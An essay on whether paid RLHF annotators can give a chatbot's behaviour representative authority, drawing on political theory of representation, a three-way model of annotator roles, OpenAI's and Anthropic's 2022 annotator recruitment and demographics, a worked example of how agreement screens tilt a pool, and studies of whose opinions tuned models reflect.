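# Can paid contractors give an AI model's behaviour representative legitimacy?

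## What it would take for paid annotators to represent the public

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called annotators to compare, rate or write model outputs. They then train the models towards the answers the annotators preferred. Many annotators work for outside vendors and follow instructions that the AI company has approved, and many live in a different country from most of the model's users. Some of their judgements are technical, but others concern politics and manners, such as how a chatbot should talk about a disputed election or which jokes it should decline to tell.

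Some researchers have therefore asked for annotator pools that look more like the public, partly in the hope that the resulting model would have some of the public's authority. Whether hired, screened and instructed workers can supply that authority depends on how companies organise the work and on what it takes to represent anybody.

### How a comparison becomes behaviour

In pre-training, a developer trains a language model to predict text from a very large body of human writing. The resulting model can continue any passage plausibly, but it also reproduces harmful patterns in that writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn this predictor into an assistant by training it towards outputs that annotators judge favourably. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps.

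Annotators begin by comparing outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One bluntly says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. An annotator shown this pair would mark one reply as better.

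Next, if several annotators judged the same pair, the company combines their answers, for instance by majority. It then uses many such results to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. Under the usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, if two replies have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If six in ten annotators prefer the warm reply, the score gap that best fits their choices is about 0.4, and if nine in ten do, it is about 2.2.

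In the last step, the company fine-tunes the language model. The model writes many replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The warm reply scores higher whether six annotators in ten chose it or nine, so training pushes the model towards warmth in both cases. When the split is six to four, the four who chose the blunt reply narrow the gap between the scores, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will be blunt four times in ten. Coyne's analysis also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

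People now provide only part of the feedback used to train models. When companies first used RLHF, Lambert recounts, human judgment was the only workable source of feedback, but since roughly the generation of GPT-4, models have been good enough to grade other models' answers at far lower cost. Leading companies still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how it wants its models to behave, but outsiders do not know how such a document translates into the instructions that annotators receive. In Constitutional AI, one version of AI grading, the designers write a list of principles and a model applies them. The shift to AI graders moves the question of representation to the people who write the principles, because the grader extends their views, whether they are the designers or a representative body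 outside the company.

### The right to decide and being right

Even if a company carried out every step well and its model gave excellent answers, that would not show that anybody had given the company or its annotators the right to choose those answers for everyone else. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns by what right somebody sets and enforces those objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept it. Abiri gives the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people a way to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust over why a handful of firms should make the rules of public speech.

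A fair procedure can also yield a bad rule. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. It also argues that an RLHF model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that those in power hold it rightfully. That belief is worth having, but a company might win it through good publicity. Defenders of representative annotation need something more demanding, the standing to give others a reason to act because one speaks for a population, whether or not one's judgment is correct. We can call this representative authority. A town council that closes a road gives drivers a reason to take another route, even if closing the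 road was a mistake. A traffic engineer who thinks the road is unsafe also gives them a reason, but only to the extent that the engineer is likely to be right.

### What Pitkin meant by representation

Most later work on representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that people use the word "representation" for several relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes these relations, three of which bear directly on annotators.

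Descriptive representation is the relation in which a group stands for a population by resembling it, as a good survey sample does. Authorisation is the act or rule by which someone receives the right to represent others; an election is the familiar case. Accountability is a representative's duty to answer to those represented, with some consequence if they object. (Pitkin also discussed symbolic representation, where a figure stands for a people as an emblem, and substantive representation, which consists in actually serving people's interests.)

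These relations can occur separately. An elected legislator is authorised by voters and accountable to them at the next election, but may resemble them very little. A survey sample resembles the population closely, but the public did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. Pitkin saw a deep conflict between resemblance and accountability, and wrote that the descriptive view left "no room for representation as accountability". Brown (2006) applies Pitkin's scheme to citizen panels in *Survey Article* and explains that people can answer for what they have done but not for who they are.

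Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, distinguishes a harder form of accountability, punishing a representative, from a softer one, requiring the representative to explain their decisions, as a supreme court does in written opinions. Annotators ordinarily face neither from the public. A user who dislikes a chatbot's manner cannot find out whose comparisons shaped it, and the person who marked the warm reply as better owes that user no explanation. A more diverse pool of annotators would resemble the public more closely, but someone else would still have to provide the accountability.

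### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne examines the same gap from the perspective of the people who design the training. He observes that they say they use human judgments but rarely say why those judgments should count. He finds three answers in the technical literature, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to settle. In the case of the panicking presenter, an annotator should choose the reply that the designers would have chosen. If the designers disagree with the choice, they have no reason not to overrule it, because the aim was to reproduce their view.

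The evidence model treats annotators as sources of information for the designers. A clinical psychologist may know which reply calms an anxious person, and a varied group of ordinary users can show which reply most people would find condescending. Coyne distinguishes the psychologist's evidence about a fact from the group's evidence about a community's opinions. Designers who ignored good evidence of either kind would be reasoning badly, but they would not be defying anyone.

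On the authority model, annotators decide on the public's behalf how the system ought to speak to anxious strangers. Because of who the annotators are, their decision directly gives the designers a reason to train the system that way, even if the designers think the decision is mistaken. Evidence, by contrast, gives them a reason to believe something, which may then give them a reason to act. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

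Each model calls for a different way of running the work. The checks in the comparison below are gold labels, which are answers the company fixed in advance, and statistics on how often annotators agree with one another.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | A random or representative sample |
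| **Instructions** | Ask which reply best fits company policy | Ask what is true or harmful, given what the annotator knows | Ask what most people would think | Ask whether the system should be able to produce the reply |
| **Validation** | Gold labels, or agreement among annotators | Agreement among annotators | Neither | Neither |
| **Aggregation** | One verdict | Usually one verdict | The share on each side | Open; majority rule is a starting point |

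The entries under validation follow from what disagreement means. If ten people are trying to guess the company's view, or estimating whether a dose of medicine is safe, a split among them is a sign of error, so agreement can be used to measure quality. If the ten stand for a public that is itself divided, a representative sample should be divided too, and training them until they agreed would remove the differences the company was paying them to represent.

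Aggregating the answers raises the same issue. If six annotators in ten call a joke offensive, the company can, on the extension model, record "offensive" and treat the other four answers as noise. On the evidence model, it wants to know a community's standards, so the finding is the sixty per cent figure, which is lost if the company records only the majority's answer. On the authority model, Coyne thinks the choice of how to aggregate is a moral one that his framework does not settle. He suggests that majority rule has the best initial claim, especially where people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can hope to win another. A minority that loses every time has no such hope. Where a minority's preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, there may therefore be reason, on both the authority and evidence models, to give its answers extra weight before computing a result.

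### Two conditions for authority

Coyne accepts that merely taking a job as an annotator doesn't give anyone authority over others. He proposes that a group of annotators could have this authority under two conditions. The group must be a random or representative sample of the general population, and the designers or their company would probably also have to consent to be bound by its decisions.

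For representative selection, he relies on philosophers who defend sortition, choosing people for a public task by lottery, as an alternative to elections. He adds that the idea is easier to accept for groups than for individuals, because a single stranger picked at random seems to have no right to tell anyone what to do, whereas a large, representative group might.

Consent is rarely explicit, but Coyne thinks one can infer it from how a company designs the annotators' role and words their task. A company that asks only whether a reply is harmful seems to be asking for information. Asking whether the system should be allowed to give the reply looks more like handing annotators a decision. Coyne argues that the same is true of simply asking which reply they prefer, when the case is hard and no independent standard settles it.

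Judged by Pitkin's distinctions, these conditions cover less than they appear to. Representative selection secures descriptive representation, and the designers' consent binds the designers, but the public authorises no one through either. Coyne says that no one has elected the annotators and that only the designers have consented to their authority. A lottery would have to provide the public's authorisation by itself.

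Political theorists disagree about whether selection by lot can authorise people to act for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who treat it as a form of authorisation in its own right. Brown doubts this. He writes that citizens might agree to have their governors chosen by lot, but that drawing the lot does not itself express agreement. He thinks random selection gives people a "lay authority" to contribute to a discussion from their own experience, but not the authority to act for other people. A middle position is that a public body could first adopt the lottery by some recognised procedure, and the people selected would get their standing from that decision. A lottery that a company holds on its own initiative would not meet this condition, because no public body has adopted it.

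Neither condition includes accountability. If Brown is right that people chosen for who they are cannot be held to account for it, then annotators should not be expected to provide accountability, and whoever organised the exercise and acted on the result must be accountable instead.

### Mixing the models, and advertising the wrong one

Companies might hope to combine the models, and some combinations work. For example, people can follow a jury's verdict both as evidence, because juries tend to find the truth, and as authority, because of how the jurors were chosen. Extension and evidence usually conflict, because under extension annotators should reflect what the designers want, while under evidence they should help establish the facts or the community's opinion. The two are compatible when the designers want the model to follow those facts or that opinion.

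Coyne holds that authority and extension are inconsistent. Annotators who represent the public have standing only because their judgment is independent of the company's. A company running an extension model picks people who agree with it, calibrates them with worked examples and overrules them when they stray, and each of these practices removes that independence. The clearest example is an agreement screen, which OpenAI used in 2022 and which admits annotators only if their judgments match the company's often enough. Even if the applicants are representative of the public, those who pass the screen are the ones who already shared the company's view.

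This argument allows some screening. Coyne accepts that an annotator's verdict must at least count as a reasonable view of, say, harmfulness, and that annotators' discretion can have limits. A company could turn away people who click at random or cannot read the language of the replies, and let the rest judge as they like. But the screening must not fail anyone for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. In practice this rule is hard to enforce, because a company can always attribute a surprising answer to carelessness.

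Vague instructions also make the models harder to tell apart. If a company tells annotators only to prefer helpful and harmless replies, some will guess at company policy, some will consult their own conscience and others will imagine what their neighbours would think. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects it partly explains the low agreement researchers often report among annotators. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators who are given preferences to follow do so or fall back on their own values. Annotators' verdicts therefore do not show whose views they express.

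Misattribution occurs when a company misdescribes its process to the public, as when it presents its annotators as independent voices while keeping the controls of the extension model. This is worse than an ordinary inaccuracy because it shifts blame. A firm that can say it deferred to representatives of the public appears to share responsibility for a harmful output, though it kept nearly all the power. Coyne calls this "agency laundering", a term borrowed from earlier writers on technology.

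Annotators also risk becoming what the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls unwitting representatives, people who don't know that an audience treats them as speaking for a group. A contractor paid by the hour to compare chatbot replies would become one if the company later told a regulator that "people" had approved the model's behaviour. Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguishes being treated this way from being authorised.

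### Can employees bind their employer?

An obvious objection to the authority model is that annotators answer to the designers, who write the task, hire the annotators or pay a vendor to do so, and decide how to count the answers. It seems odd that annotators could have authority over the people they answer to.

Coyne replies that institutions do this regularly. Someone with authority can delegate it, and can even create an office with power over its creator. Governments set up agencies to make decisions independently of ministers, or to supervise ministers. A company could similarly fix the values and the counting rule in advance and then not interfere.

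This reply answers the claim of impossibility, but it is weaker as a description of how companies buy judgments. An agency's independence depends on protections, typically limits on dismissing its members and a law that defines its powers. The commercial arrangements that Lambert describes leave control with the buyer. In his example of a fairly small contract, worth about half a million dollars, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The customer uses the early weeks to adjust its goals and methods, and expects to discard a larger share of the early data as poor. He thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. This is sensible purchasing, but a buyer that may inspect the answers, revise the instructions and discard what it does not want has not agreed to be bound by the results, whatever it claims publicly. To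 meet Coyne's condition, a company would need to commit itself before seeing the results, and somebody outside it would need to be able to check whether it had kept its word.

A second difficulty is the source of the delegated authority. A government that creates an agency passes on power that it holds, at least in theory, from the public. A company's power over its chatbot comes from owning it, so it can delegate only an owner's authority. Abiri describes a similar limit in Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up as a court-like body with a charter. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and can justify how the company moderates speech, but not its power to do so, because no political community authorised that power.

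Coyne could answer that the public's authority comes from the representative selection of the annotators, not from the company, whose consent merely removes an obstacle. I think that is the best reading, but it makes the authority depend entirely on the lottery, which is the part of the account to which Brown's doubt applies.

### When the company should keep the decision

This does not show that companies should hand over every choice. Coyne gives two reasons for preferring extension in some cases. First, developers own their systems, and how those systems address people affects the developers' reputation and perhaps even their free speech. Second, if a chatbot causes harm after its makers applied their own standards, it is clear who is responsible, whereas spreading the decision among experts and citizens can leave no one responsible. But extension also faces the charge of elitism and paternalism,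 because it lets a small and arbitrary group decide for a very large one.

Which consideration matters most depends on the question. Coyne thinks a chatbot's makers should decide whether it sounds excited or neutral, so the choice between the blunt and the warm reply to the panicking presenter may need no public mandate. He recommends evidence from people who know the subject for questions such as the right dose of a medicine. He thinks whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song depends on what the community thinks, and that a company should find that out. He reserves authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question of who won has a factual answer, but thinks the choice between answering and refusing calls for democratic input.

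He therefore advises companies to split annotation into separate streams, one for each quality, and to choose a model for each. This costs more, and the company must still sort the questions into matters of style, fact and politics before any public body gives its views. Some questions, such as a chatbot's tone on immigration, could belong to more than one category. Someone must also decide how much each stream counts when they conflict. Coyne notes that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, and that the question of whether designers, experts or the public should decide applies to the weighting too.

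A company that openly hires people to apply its own policy makes no false claim about them. The harder cases arise when someone pays ordinary people for their judgments and then treats those judgments as the public's. Payment alone does not invalidate such a claim. Democracies have long paid representatives so that people without private wealth can serve. Five questions help assess what else matters, and they apply to juries and surveys as well as to annotators.

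1. **Whom did the organisers draw, and from what population?** A pool can mirror a country, a company's customers or merely the people who were looking for this kind of work, and it can speak at most for the population it came from.
2. **What did they screen for?** Tests of attention or language leave people free to disagree with the organisers. An agreement screen does not.
3. **What does the pay depend on?** A flat sum for turning up rewards no particular answer. If next week's work depends on matching gold labels, the money rewards extension.
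4. **Could the judges decide independently of the payer?** Detailed instructions, corrections and the threat of removal all reduce independence, even when the original selection was random.
5. **What force did the answer have, and who answers to the public for it?** Between a binding decision and advice that the recipient may ignore there are intermediate arrangements. Brown mentions citizen panels that obtained symbolic "contracts" from lawmakers, who undertook either to adopt the panel's recommendations or to explain in public why they had rejected them.

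## The annotators hired by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

To answer these questions about a commercial model, an outsider needs facts that companies seldom publish. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a research paper that supplied many of these facts, including where the researchers found their annotators, how they chose and instructed them and, roughly, who they were. Both companies replaced the models in those papers long ago, but neither has published as much about its annotators since.

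### OpenAI's four tests

InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into one that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it with about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers and, for about 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most disagreements between contractors went undetected.

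Candidates for this work faced four tests:

1. They flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. The researchers had marked the same passages and measured how often the candidate agreed with them.
2. They ranked several answers to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the result with their own rankings.
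3. They wrote replies to prompts that called for tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75 per cent agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. They describe these as "soft" cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise what would offend many different groups, but it felt unable, for legal reasons, to hire people by demographic criteria. Its fourth test therefore asked candidates which groups they knew about, whether or not they belonged to them. Coyne classes the programme as extension, and regards the testing on sensitive speech as a minor case of "self-defeat", in which parts of a process work against each other. OpenAI wanted independent knowledge from people it otherwise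 chose for agreeing with its researchers.

After hiring the contractors, Ouyang and colleagues trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this instruction was partly responsible for InstructGPT's hedging. When someone asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

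OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the contractors. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because they supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list from which OpenAI admitted those customers had started with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and OpenAI never presented the contractors as speaking for the public.

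### What a pass mark does to a pool

A small calculation gives an idea of how far an agreement screen can tilt a pool. Suppose that half of a population matches the researchers on 85 per cent of test items and the other half on 65 per cent. Everyone takes a test of 20 items, and the pass mark is 15. If p is a person's rate of matching, the chance of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 15 to 20.

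This comes to about 93 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second. If 500 people from each group applied, about 466 from the first and 123 from the second would pass, so the first group would fill 79 per cent of the places.

Suppose that the two groups also disagree about the panicking presenter, with the first preferring the warm reply and the second the blunt one. The population is evenly divided, so a reward model trained on a fair sample of it would score the two replies equally. In the admitted pool, however, the split would be 79 to 21, and a reward model trained on that pool using the Bradley–Terry formula would score the warm reply about 1.3 higher. The company would then train its chatbot to favour warmth, although the population as a whole doesn't prefer it.

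The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen:

| Test | First group passing | Second group passing | First group's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, pass mark 15, match rates 85% and 65% | 93% | 25% | 79% |
| The same, with a pass mark of 12 | over 99% | 76% | 57% |
| The same as the first row, with match rates of 80% and 70% | 80% | 42% | 66% |
| 100 items, pass mark 75, match rates 85% and 65% | over 99% | 2% | 98% |

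The longer test in the last row excludes more of the second group because some of them passed the shorter one by luck, and a longer test leaves less to luck. This may be surprising, since a longer test is normally better. The calculation treats the items as independent, but someone who disagrees with the researchers over one joke about religion will probably disagree over the next. That would spread out the scores within each group and weaken the effect.

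The most important assumption is about why the second group matches less often. If its members are careless, the screen removes errors and the public loses nothing. If they find different things offensive, the screen removes a point of view. The test scores look the same in both cases, but a company could tell them apart by showing people the same items again a week later. Careless people would tend to contradict themselves, while those with a different view would mostly repeat their answers.

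How far this happened at OpenAI is unknown, because Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many candidates failed the screening test or who they were. They also hired a second set of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. This is some evidence that the screening made little difference, but the comparison was easy to judge because InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions and GPT-3 often did not follow them.

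The researchers also divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72 per cent of the time, and of contractors in the remaining group 70 per cent of the time. Everyone in the experiment had passed the same screen, so it can't show what the rejected candidates would have chosen. The work also rarely involved values. Only about 7 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgement, so two people could agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about abortion.

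The 75 per cent mark was also demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers had agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, but OpenAI seems to have been asking candidates to agree with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let their annotators interpret the words "as they see fit". They recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added workers from Upwork. Each annotator chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two replies at every turn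 and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

The researchers did not screen annotators for agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of the replies, so they spot-checked the writing. Roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers chose a "select" group from among them to keep working with. They also banned a few people for very poor work. Annotators were therefore free to disagree with the company about what was harmful, though a test of sophisticated writing in English tends to favour educated people and native speakers.

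The results reflect the lack of screening. Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50 per cent. If Anthropic had applied OpenAI's pass mark to these comparisons, its average annotator would have failed.

Anthropic tested agreement as a measure of quality by having annotators review one another's conversations. Annotators who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, and Bai and colleagues concluded that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. The finding is also evidence against agreement screens more generally, because rewarding agreement in open-ended work gives people a reason to avoid subjects that divide the public.

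Written guidance, with worked examples, limited the annotators' freedom by specifying that the AI should be polite, decline to help with anything highly inappropriate and never pretend to have a family or pets. The researchers also talked to the select group daily on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed hard cases. Coyne, who classes this programme as evidence, thinks these conversations diluted the annotators' judgement with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably.

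Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from "the 'wisdom of the crowd'". Crowds usually judge well when many people assess the same thing and their errors cancel out. Here each annotator compared replies within their own conversation, so normally nobody else judged the same pair. Their judgements were combined only in training the reward model, and a few dozen people had supplied most of the training data.

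Both companies surveyed their annotators:

| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, others | All based in the US | All or nearly all based in the US |

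OpenAI's column is less reliable than Anthropic's because the survey was voluntary and fewer than half of the team seem to have answered it. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so "22 per cent Filipino" means four people. Anthropic's figures show that its workers were not representative even of the country most of them came from. Only one of the 115 general workers was Hispanic, compared with nearly one in five people in that country. Nobody in the select group, which received the high-priority tasks, was over 54. Neither company's published figures cover religion or political views, which matter most when deciding whether to treat these people's judgements on political questions as the public's.

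The annotators' answers also did not bind either company. Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference, and its researchers chose how to mix the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues report that adjusting the balance between the two goals could produce a model that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or one that nearly always engaged with them. The way the assistant handled a political argument therefore depended a great deal on a choice the annotators did not control.

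### Whose opinions the tuned models gave

A year later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested the models themselves in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and put them to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs, a smaller company. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

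Their score accounts for the order of the answers. They number the options and calculate how far the model's probabilities would have to shift along the scale to match the human answers, which is called the Wasserstein distance. They divide this by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model certain of the second option scores 0.67, and one certain of the last scores 0.

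Some of the scores, averaged over all the questions, are below. The tuned models are those the companies had trained further on human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI, untuned (davinci) | OpenAI, tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21, untuned (j1-grande) | AI21, tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
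| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's untuned model came closest to the views of moderates and people on low incomes, while its tuned model came closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift towards the well educated. AI21's tuned model remained closest to moderates and people on low incomes, though it also moved away from conservatives. Tuning on human feedback evidently does not have to produce the pattern seen at OpenAI.

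The table shows that OpenAI's tuned model was further from every group, including liberals, than the untuned model was. It ended up nearest to liberals because it had moved away from them least, which differs slightly from the common summary that tuning made the models liberal. The distance grew mainly because the model had almost stopped expressing a range of views. On most questions it gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas real Democrats differ among themselves. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, the model matched liberals and moderates well. It reproduced a typical liberal's answers but not the spread of opinion that a representative sample is supposed to preserve.

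The annotators may have caused this pattern. OpenAI had reported that its contractors were young and well educated, and that none of those who answered its survey were over 65, one of the groups that every model matched poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that they cannot infer the annotators' views from the model's answers, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial systems. Also, most of the contractors who answered the survey were not American, and a poll of Americans cannot show whether a model has picked up the opinions of Filipinos or Bangladeshis. The researchers' instructions, the customers' prompts and the training method could also have contributed.

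The test is also limited because a model that picks an option in a poll may behave differently in conversation. Even the models closest to liberals overall gave answers closer to those of conservatives on topics such as religion. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the gaps between groups remained.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions reward models favour, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, an international poll, to study seven models, including GPT-5. An outsider could not compare the results for a model as recent as GPT-5 with its annotators, because OpenAI has stopped describing them.

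### What companies and researchers disclose now

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents on six families of models from five companies to answer ten questions, including how each company hires, selects and prepares its annotators. He found nothing on this in OpenAI's documents after the InstructGPT paper, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic says in its documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it uses several "data work platforms" to engage and manage workers, and lists the kinds of task involved. When describing its first Gemini model, Google said it considers diversity of age, ethnicity and gender presentation for "certain" data projects, but Chalkidis could not tell whether these included collecting preferences.

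Chalkidis's audit ends in September 2025. Up to then, nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could say what population a current model's annotators came from or what screening they had passed. The older figures are also easy to misread. Even Chalkidis takes the 53 per cent of OpenAI's respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian to be the share living in Southeast Asia.

Academic researchers face less commercial pressure to keep such things secret, yet they often leave them out too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers used an AI model to extract the details, after checking that it matched a hand-coded sample about as well as human coders matched one another.

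Authors said how they had recruited annotators in 90 per cent of tasks and described their expertise in 87 per cent. They reported the annotators' language proficiency in only 24 per cent and their training in 19 per cent, and often omitted demographics. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias, where an annotator's background matters, reported demographics somewhat more often but were not better documented overall. In the hand-coded sample of 72 tasks, no report gave the annotators' political orientation.

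Kunilovskaya and colleagues rightly point out that a missing detail does not prove that the researchers neglected it, and that nobody should collect sensitive personal data without a good reason. An AI company could still publish demographic totals for a whole workforce, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022, without identifying anyone. Without such totals, it cannot show that its annotators resemble the public, which is the easiest part of representation to demonstrate.

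### Experts who write rubrics

AI companies now rely more on annotators with credentials, such as doctors, lawyers and software engineers. These experts often write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain, with points attached to each. A grading model then checks answers against the rubric, and the total points serve as the reward in training.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a fever in a six-week-old baby. A doctor's rubric might give ten points for telling the parent to seek medical care at once and three for a calm tone, and take away five for suggesting a home remedy. The grader can apply this rubric to thousands of answers, so it can have far more influence than a single comparison, and it matters more who writes it.

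Credentials support a claim to knowledge, not a claim to represent anyone. In Coyne's terms, a doctor's rubric is evidence, and it counts because the doctor is likely to be right about fevers in newborns.

A single rubric can mix questions of fact with questions for the public. The baby's need for urgent care is a medical fact. Whether a calm tone deserves three points or six depends partly on medicine, since frightened parents may act badly, and partly on how people want to be spoken to. Doctors may have useful experience of what people want, but a medical degree does not give them the right to decide it for everyone. In a rubric on abortion or assisted dying, far more of the points would depend on moral judgments, and the expert's training would justify fewer of them.

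Someone might object that expertise isn't confined to people with degrees. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position are often best placed to know how a decision will harm them. A wheelchair user may notice condescension in a reply that a doctor would approve. This is a good argument for a varied pool of annotators, but such a pool differs from a representative sample. A company that wants to discover as many kinds of harm as possible should recruit people from small groups well beyond their share of the population, while one that wants to mirror the public should keep to the population's proportions, or at least restore them when it counts the answers. Recruiting more people from small groups improves the evidence about harm, but it doesn't give anyone a mandate.

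Experts can hold public authority, as doctors do when a government appoints them to decide which medicines may be sold. A doctor hired by a data vendor to write rubrics has medical knowledge but no such appointment.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that they thought researchers alone should not decide how AI models behave, and complained that private companies were making such choices opaquely. They speculated that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce a high-quality set of comparisons for companies to train on, governed in a way that gave more of society a say. They did not work out who would appoint the experts or what would oblige a company to use their data.

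## Raters given company guidelines on political questions

Companies give annotators written guidelines on what to judge. On a political question, these may let annotators use their own judgement or leave them little to do but apply the company's rules. If the guidelines settle the political point, it hardly matters whether the annotators resemble the public, because any careful reader would reach the same answer.

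### What three companies told their annotators

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which published some of its guidelines. It explained them in a blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. Annotators, whom OpenAI called reviewers, followed the guidelines when rating sample outputs. Some guidance was specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some was broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI told the annotators not to favour any political group, and its staff met them every week to answer questions.

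*‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), an article in Fortune magazine, described the guidelines, which had a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT could give a user an argument for using more fossil fuels. It could not argue in its own voice for genocide or terrorist attacks, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was working to share aggregate demographics for these annotators, but none appeared in the later documents that Chalkidis examined.

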